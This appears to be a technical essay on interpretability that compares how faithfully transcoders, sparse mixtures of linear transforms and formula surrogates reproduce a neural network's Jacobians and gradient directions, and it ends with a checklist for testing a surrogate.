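Computing two full Jacobians for every token would be extremely expensive. Let M be their difference and v a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The i-th entry of Mv is Σⱼ Mᵢⱼvⱼ. When one squares this and averages over v, the cross terms vanish and Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ² remains, so

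average of ‖Mv‖² = ‖M‖²

So we only need to find how each layer's output responds to a small step along v. In the example above, M has zeros on the diagonal and −1 in the other six places, so ‖M‖² is 6. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random, ‖Mv‖² is 12 for the two vectors whose entries are all equal and 4 for the other six, so the average is 6. Czarnecki and colleagues similarly used random weights for distillation, but they combined the outputs instead of the inputs.

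The penalty removed the feature for p from Olah's transcoder, but the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the note very preliminary and does not present the penalty as the ideal solution.

One of Olah's concerns is that a transcoder can have features that greatly change its Jacobian while adding almost nothing to its output. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.999) is only 0.001 at x = 1 but has a slope of 100. A penalty on the size of activations is small for such a feature, so Olah reduces the problem by using a penalty that comes closer to counting the active features.

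A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, Olah expects the concept to produce one large singular value and nine small ones. The small ones are a side effect of sharing neurons, and a readable replacement should leave them out. On this view, a transcoder's low rank is partly desirable. But nobody has an independent way to tell which part of a real Jacobian is a side effect, so we don't know what cosine similarity a good transcoder should reach.

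In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead keep the original MLP and train sparse autoencoders at its input and output so that the Jacobian between the two sets of features has few large entries.

### Replacing features with linear transforms

If low rank is what holds transcoders back, one can build the replacement from larger pieces. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compute

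ŷ(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

where φ is the function that switches a transform on or off. An active piece applies a whole matrix, UₜVₜ, to the input instead of adding a multiple of one fixed vector. The matrices have ranks from 32 to 512. Ten active transforms of rank 64 can give a Jacobian with a rank of up to 640, while ten active transcoder features give at most 10.

On an 18-layer research model, these mixtures had a substantially higher Jacobian cosine than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active pieces. The transcoders' cosine appeared to fall with size, while the mixtures' was more stable. In a separate test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures reproduced an MLP's output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

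Lindsey and colleagues attribute the higher cosine to the higher rank. This is convincing, but it doesn't explain why larger transcoders do worse, because the ceiling depends on the number of active features, not the total number. Larger transcoders may do worse because they have room for more specialised features. Lindsey and colleagues had found that transcoders handle addition with features for individual cases, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A collection of narrow cases can reproduce a function's values without reproducing its slopes, as Olah's feature for p does on a small scale.

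Replacements with the same number of active pieces can also differ in how easy they are to interpret. A transform of rank 512 can do far more than a single feature, and Lindsey and colleagues found it harder to interpret what a transform does than to interpret when it is active. The improvement in the Jacobian may therefore come partly from leaving more of the computation unexplained inside each piece.

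In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar design, in which each piece can have full rank. It gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders across 108 sparse layers in four language models. They measured accuracy by outputs and next-token predictions, so their results support the argument about rank but do not show whether the Jacobians agree.

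### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They found many features that nearly duplicate a single neuron of the original MLP, and called them neuron features. A feature counts as one if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with the input and output directions of the same neuron. (The neurons in these models multiply two weighted sums together, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat positive and negative activations as two separate units.)

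Neuron features are a minority of all features but active much more often than the rest. The table shows their share in a layer about two thirds of the way through each of four Gemma 3 models, for transcoders with 262,000 features and a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Share of all features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
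| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the other features alone. A cosine of 0.05 is very little agreement, though it is far above the chance level of 1/2560, or 0.0004. The two groups' cosines don't sum to the whole transcoder's. If the groups' Jacobians were equally large and at right angles to each other, the whole transcoder's cosine would be only about 0.25, lower than the observed 0.3. The neuron features therefore seem to account for most of the transcoder's Jacobian as well as most of its agreement with the MLP.

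Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a much simpler replacement, which keeps the original neurons with the largest activations and sets the others to zero. When it kept as many neurons as the transcoder had active features, it scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B. It also came fairly close to the ceiling set by the singular values, so sparsity is not the main reason for the transcoders' low scores.

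The pruned neurons have an advantage in this comparison, because the MLP's Jacobian is exactly the sum of its neurons' terms and the pruned version keeps some of those terms unchanged, while a neuron feature only approximates its neuron's term. The cosine between two terms dᵢeᵢᵀ is the product of the cosines between their decoders and between their encoders, so a feature that barely passes the threshold of 0.7 on both has a cosine of about 0.49 with its neuron's term. But a good feature that combined several neurons would also agree with the Jacobian, and the features that aren't neuron features mostly don't.

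The pruned neurons also preserved the model's next-token predictions better than transcoders did, once Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction to the neurons' output. The transcoders still reproduced the MLP's output more closely. However, the correction was trained partly to match the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are ordinarily trained only to match the layer's output, so the comparison on predictions favours the neurons.

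#### Are the other features arbitrary?

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the features that don't copy neurons come partly from the random starting weights. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those weights and looked for features that appeared in both. The number of recurring features depended on the transcoders' design. With 262,000 features, transcoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features had about 14,000 features that copy neurons and 21,000 recurring ones. Transcoders that give each feature its own threshold had about 13,000 that copy neurons and 67,000 recurring ones. At least 54,000 recurring features in the second design did not copy neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave them unexplained. The transcoders in the Jacobian tests also used the second design, so their low agreement with the MLP does not imply that their features are random.

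These features can also help recognise text. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the feature and the neuron in Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the pair 75.6% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. But a feature that reliably detects a phrase may not describe how the MLP computes its output.

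#### Small changes and interventions

Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that they tested only first-order agreement, which concerns very small changes in the input. Researchers usually check explanations with larger changes, such as removing a feature altogether. Neurons or features may switch on or off during these larger changes, and the Jacobian at the starting point doesn't capture that.

Removing groups of features separately can miss an effect that appears when they are removed together, as one of their own experiments shows. In a transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, they found 87 features involved in addition. Of these, 63 wrote to the output in nearly the same direction as a neuron, and 24 were less closely aligned. The model normally answered 94.3% of the addition problems correctly. Removing the contributions of the 63 features reduced this to 75.2%, while removing those of the 24 had no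 noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are probably artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 evidently matter once the other 63 are gone.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the token's vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. These give shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders do, as the average path from the input to the prediction had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

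To test mechanistic faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbations in the original model and in a replacement that they had corrected to give identical outputs on the prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error came from direction rather than magnitude, because a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The 0.8 is not comparable with the 0.3 for Gemma, because the models, transcoders and perturbations were all different.

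Shorter paths can also leave out real steps. On a prompt that asked which country goes with Copenhagen as Croatia goes with Zagreb, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the model itself does work this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

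Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) that the training encourages such omissions. Activating a new feature in a later layer adds to the sparsity penalty, but letting an already active feature write to that layer adds little. A common penalty uses the length of all of a feature's decoders joined into one vector, so writing equally strongly to four layers incurs only twice the penalty of writing to one.

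A small two-layer model demonstrates this. It determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1), and computes g and h the same way from c and d. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it used no second-layer features, and its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly.

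Comparing Jacobians layer by layer would expose this. When both pairs differ, the original second layer's output has a slope of 1 with respect to each of e, f, g and h, but the transcoder's has a slope of zero. Intervening between the layers also reveals the difference. If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1, and setting e to zero changes the original's answer from 1 to 0 but leaves the transcoder's at 1.

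The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a cross-layer feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But even a feature that correctly described a computation spread over several layers might not resemble any single neuron.

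Lange and colleagues also compared explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had only memorised the passage, while ordinary transcoders also showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features changed the form of the predicted verb in both the real licence and an invented one, which supports the ordinary transcoders' explanation. But Lange and colleagues could not establish which explanation was right, because nobody knows the model's true computation.

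## When does agreement in direction make an explanation faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If a judge uses a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because the judge will believe it.

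Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find an input on which the explanation is wrong. It is more useful to know for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough.

This definition doesn't specify what a network's reasoning process is. A surrogate g can be faithful to at least four different things, and a match in gradient direction is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

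| Faithful to | What has to match | Does f = φ(g) with φ increasing secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs | Values of f and g | Only after someone fits φ |
| The quantity the network computes | Level sets and their order | Yes |
| The network's internal mechanism | Intermediate steps | No |
| The world the data describe | Causes of the outcome | No |

Researchers often use the same words for different rows of this table. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, and reports that the literature often treats faithfulness, truthfulness and fidelity as interchangeable. For readable surrogates, 34 of the publications compare the surrogate's outputs with the network's, and only three test what the review calls internal faithfulness. Those three compare which inputs matter most to each model, or which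 changes to an input would alter each model's answer, without looking inside the network. Comparing gradient directions is also a test of internal faithfulness in this sense.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of test can decide which explanation counts as more faithful. The paper recommends stating what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. For gradient directions, the claim is that f = φ(g) for some increasing φ, the comparisons are between each sampled input and points a tiny step away, and the results are usually combined by averaging the cosines.

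### What a shared direction secures

Suppose f = φ(g) throughout some region, where φ has positive slope. For any two inputs a and b in the region, f(a) is greater than f(b) exactly when g(a) is greater than g(b), so the surrogate ranks these inputs in the same order as the network. The two functions also have the same level sets, so every decision boundary of the network there is a threshold on g.

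Local trade-offs are the same too, because φ′ cancels from the ratio of two partial derivatives. For g = x1² + 2x2² at (1, 1), the partial derivatives are 2 and 4. Raising x1 by 0.02 therefore very nearly offsets lowering x2 by 0.01, whatever φ is.

Some popular kinds of explanation depend only on these properties. One is the counterfactual, the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. If the boundary is g = 1, the point on it nearest to (2, 0) is (1, 0) for both f and g.

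Another kind of explanation selects a few features as important. The criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse include comprehensiveness, which measures how much deleting the chosen features lowers the score, and sufficiency, which measures how much keeping only those features lowers it. The starting score is fixed for a given input, so each criterion ranks the possible choices of features by the score after the input is altered. An increasing φ preserves that ranking, provided the altered inputs stay in the region where f = φ(g).

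A third criterion, infidelity, measures how well the weights in an explanation predict the size of each change in the score. An explanation that is perfect for g can do badly on this criterion when applied to f.

### What it leaves out

The surrogate g and the network f have different values, and equal changes in g can correspond to very unequal changes in f. This can mislead readers about whether inputs act independently in the network. Suppose the network multiplies two positive inputs, f = x1x2, and the search returns g = ln x1 + ln x2. The gradient directions match everywhere, because f = e^g. Raising x1 from 1 to 2 always adds about 0.69 to g, but it adds 1 to f if x2 is 1 and 10 if x2 is 10. Whether two inputs interact depends on the scale used for the output, which the gradient directions don't determine.

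#### One function, two mechanisms

Nor do the gradients determine the steps of the computation. Consider two small networks whose hidden units square a weighted sum of the inputs:

- Network A computes x1² and x2², then adds the first to twice the second.
- Network B computes (x1 + x2)² and (x1 − 2x2)², then adds two thirds of the first to one third of the second.

Multiplying out B's squares cancels the x1x2 terms and leaves x1² + 2x2², so the two networks and their gradients agree at every input. This formula is a perfect surrogate for both networks, but only A works the way it suggests. At (1, 1), the hidden units of A are 1 and 1, while those of B are 4 and 1. Setting the first hidden unit to zero makes A return 2 and B return one third.

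Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. The formula is behaviourally faithful to both A and B, but explanatorily faithful only to A. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the distinction and stresses that explanatory faithfulness is relative to a data distribution and may be approximate.

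Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A and B are a counterexample, because they make the same predictions but reason differently. Comparing their Jacobians can't distinguish them, because they respond identically to their inputs. The comparison exposed the extra feature in Olah's toy transcoder because that feature changed how the layer responded to its inputs.

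Large networks may contain several mechanisms for one task. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that networks often model the same concept separately in different contexts, even though one mechanism would be enough. If so, a single formula could match the network's behaviour everywhere without describing any of its mechanisms.

Gradient directions can still provide evidence about the mechanism if one computes them for the hidden units, as Patel and Wetzel did for single neurons. At (1, 1), the gradient of A's first unit points along (1, 0), the same direction as the gradient of x1². The gradient of B's first unit points along (0.707, 0.707), so its cosine similarity with the gradient of x1² is only 0.707. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a mechanistic explanation has to specify both an algorithm and where in the network each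 part happens. Matching the hidden units' gradient directions helps locate the parts. To confirm that later layers use these units as the algorithm specifies, one would also have to change the units' values and observe the output.

### Would a wholly faithful surrogate be the original model?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that explanations "must be wrong." She argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so users can't fully trust it.

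Rudin adds that even a surrogate with nearly identical outputs may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a program that used only those two could have produced similar scores. Comparing how the two models respond to a change in race alone would have shown whether COMPAS also depended on race, but outsiders could not run that test because COMPAS is proprietary.

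If f = φ(g), the surrogate g differs from the network f only by φ, so everything g implies about rankings, level sets and trade-offs is true of f. This partly answers Rudin's main argument. Leaving out φ makes the explanation incomplete, but it leads to an error only if someone reads g's values as the network's.

But once g is known, fitting φ is a problem in one variable, and φ(g) then computes the same function as the network. If φ(g) is readable, there is little reason to keep using the network, and Rudin recommends using the readable model instead. The network still helped find the formula, and Rudin accepts this use. She says opaque models can be valuable for discovering knowledge, even for high-stakes decisions.

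#### How often a readable g exists

Some g always exists, because g can be f itself, but it is hard to find one that people can read. Leaving out φ helps less as the number of inputs grows. With n inputs, the gradient is described by one number for its length and n − 1 for its direction, and g has to match the direction. Ignoring the length removes half of what there is to explain when there are two inputs, but only 0.1% when there are 1,000. A complicated network therefore has a simple g only if nearly all of its complexity lies in a function of one variable.

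The successes so far give little evidence of how common this is. Wetzel's experiments, and Patel and Wetzel's, all began with quantities that have short formulas. Even among the sixteen textbook-style formulas that AI Feynman 2.0 newly solved, Udrescu and colleagues marked only three as having the form φ(g). None of these experiments involved a network trained on photographs or ordinary text. For such networks, the realistic aim is a g whose gradients point in roughly the same direction as the network's in some region, the kind of graded faithfulness Jacovi and Goldberg call for.

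### Faithful to the network but not to the data

People often want an explanation to show why a network predicts so well. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that a linear surrogate can fit a network closely and still fail to show this. The paper measures fidelity with a linearity score, the share of the variance in the network's outputs that a linear surrogate explains.

On a data set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate described the network well, with a linearity score of 0.92, but it predicted the costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on them. The network explained 87% of the variance in the actual costs, the directly trained linear model explained 78%, and the surrogate explained 67%.

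No linear surrogate could have reproduced the network's advantage over the directly trained model, which is already the best linear fit to its data. The further drop from 78% to 67% is puzzling. If the surrogate were the least-squares fit to the network on the same data, it would differ from the direct model by exactly the linear part of the network's errors. That part would have to be 11% of the variance in costs, out of a total error of 13%, so a linear correction would raise the network's score from 87% to 98%. More likely, the surrogate was not the best linear fit to the network on the data that Eshbaugh used for scoring.

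An exact match in direction would avoid the problem, because φ(g) makes the same predictions as the network and so keeps all of the network's advantage. The linearity score can't detect such a match when φ is curved. For example, if g is linear and normally distributed with mean zero, and the network computes g³, the gradients point in the same direction wherever they are nonzero, but the linearity score is only 0.6.

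Another of Eshbaugh's experiments, on Californian house prices, shows that agreement on one range of inputs is weak evidence of agreement on another. He trained a network and a linear surrogate on the middle 80% of homes by income, then tested them on the poorest and richest tenths as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Even where fidelity was about the same, the more accurate model differed. The network had the lower typical error in the middle range (0.52, against 0.72 for the surrogate), while the surrogate had the lower error in the richest tenth (0.84, against 0.93 for the network).

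Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing surrogates with readable models trained directly on the data. If the direct model predicts as well as φ(g), deriving a surrogate from a network has not improved accuracy, though g may still be useful as a description of the network.

#### From the network to the world

A surrogate could be faithful to an accurate network and still be wrong about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The heatmaps were correct, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis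 only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

Telling the markers apart from signs of disease required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from, because nothing in the heatmaps distinguished them. Testing on more hospitals exposed the problem here, but it would not have if the misleading feature had accompanied the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin give patient positioning as a possible example. A network that relied on position would then make the same predictions on every available patient as one that relied on signs of the disease.

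They argue that even a perfectly accurate network with a perfectly faithful explanation provides only a hypothesis about how the phenomenon works. The same is true of formulas. Wetzel's seventh experiment showed that the same labels can lead to classifiers based on different quantities. When Patel and Wetzel's search returned the energy of a particle, they could recognise it as a conserved quantity because physicists had independently established that energy is conserved in such systems. A formula from a less familiar system would need to be tested on the system itself.

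### When imperfect concept labels are good enough

Some readable models use human concepts instead of formulas. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model takes the activations of an existing network, converts them into scores for concepts such as "striped" or "red", and predicts the class from those scores. Training the conversion requires images labelled with the concepts. Such images are scarce, so researchers often use another AI model to label them.

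Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, work out when such surrogate labels suffice. Let a be the activations for an image, c the true label and c̃ the surrogate label. Training on the surrogate labels ends at weights that minimise the loss for c̃. At those weights, the slope of the loss for the true labels, with respect to the weights, is proportional to

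average of (c̃ − c) a

If this average is zero, the weights are also best for the true labels. It is zero if the surrogate labels are correct, or if their errors are uncorrelated with the activations. Systematic errors do harm, for example when the labelling model assigns the label "boat" wherever it detects water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes whose true concepts they knew. In the table, the trained classifier learned to predict the class from the concept scores, while the correct rule predicts it from the same scores using the known relation between concepts and classes.

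| Source of concept labels | Accuracy of concepts | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect every time, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. It can succeed by recovering the original activations from the scores. In a separate experiment on photographs, classifiers using random, meaningless scores were almost as accurate as those using the same number of named-concept scores.

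Random errors do little harm, but the theorem doesn't quite explain why. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random produces errors that depend on the true labels, because a flip can only lower the label of a concept that is present or raise the label of one that is absent. On average, a true label of 0 becomes 0.25 and a true label of 1 becomes 0.75. The average surrogate label is therefore an increasing function of the true one, which makes it another harmless φ, and a cut-off at one half still gives the right answer.

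The same model's concepts are faithful in their outputs but not in their gradients. Each concept score comes from a direction in activation space, which is in effect the score's gradient. With 25% random errors, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the true ones, compared with 0.96 for another method trained on correct labels. The similarity is probably so low because the activations vary in far fewer directions than they have components, so very different gradients can give the same scores on real images.

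### How to check a surrogate

Someone who has found a promising g can test the claim that f = φ(g) as follows:

1. State which output f is, which inputs the claim covers, and how the inputs are scaled.
2. Choose between g and −g on the inputs used in the search, then keep that sign.
3. Compute both gradients at new inputs that played no part in the search.
4. Set a minimum gradient length in advance, exclude inputs below it, and report how many there are and where they lie.
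5. Report the spread of the cosines, including the lowest values, as well as the mean.
6. Plot f against g.

New inputs are easy to obtain because they need no labels, only gradients computed from the network. They should come from every part of the region the claim covers, since a search can produce a surrogate that fits where it had many samples and fails elsewhere.

Very different situations can produce the same mean cosine. A mean of 0.98 could result from gradients that are all about 11 degrees apart, or from gradients that match perfectly at 99% of inputs and point in opposite directions at the other 1%. In the first case, g is slightly wrong everywhere. In the second, the network reverses its response in a small region, which might be the most important thing to know about it.

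Excluding inputs with zero or tiny gradients also needs care. A gradient has no direction where it is zero and an unreliable one where it is tiny, but the relation between f and g may change at those inputs. In the earlier counterexample, f is x1² on the left half of a square and 2x1² on the right, while g is x1² throughout. The cosine is 1 everywhere except on the line between the two halves, x1 = 0, where both gradients are zero.

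In this example, the plotted points form two branches instead of one rising curve, so no single φ exists, which the cosines alone don't show. The functions f and g rank about 7% of randomly chosen input pairs in opposite orders. The corrected converse rules out such branches when the level sets of g are connected, but plotting is usually easier than proving connectedness.

With a real network, the points will form a band instead of a thin curve. Fitting a rising curve to half of the points and measuring the error on the other half shows how much of f depends on something other than g. A plot of the ratio of the gradients' lengths against g is often more sensitive. That ratio equals φ′(g), so it too should form a single curve. In the counterexample, the ratio is 1 on the left and 2 on the right.

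A clean plot can't replace the cosines, because it covers only the plotted inputs. For example, if a network uses only the first of the two temperature sensors that always agree, and its surrogate averages both, the plot would be a perfect straight line even though the two models' gradients are 45 degrees apart.
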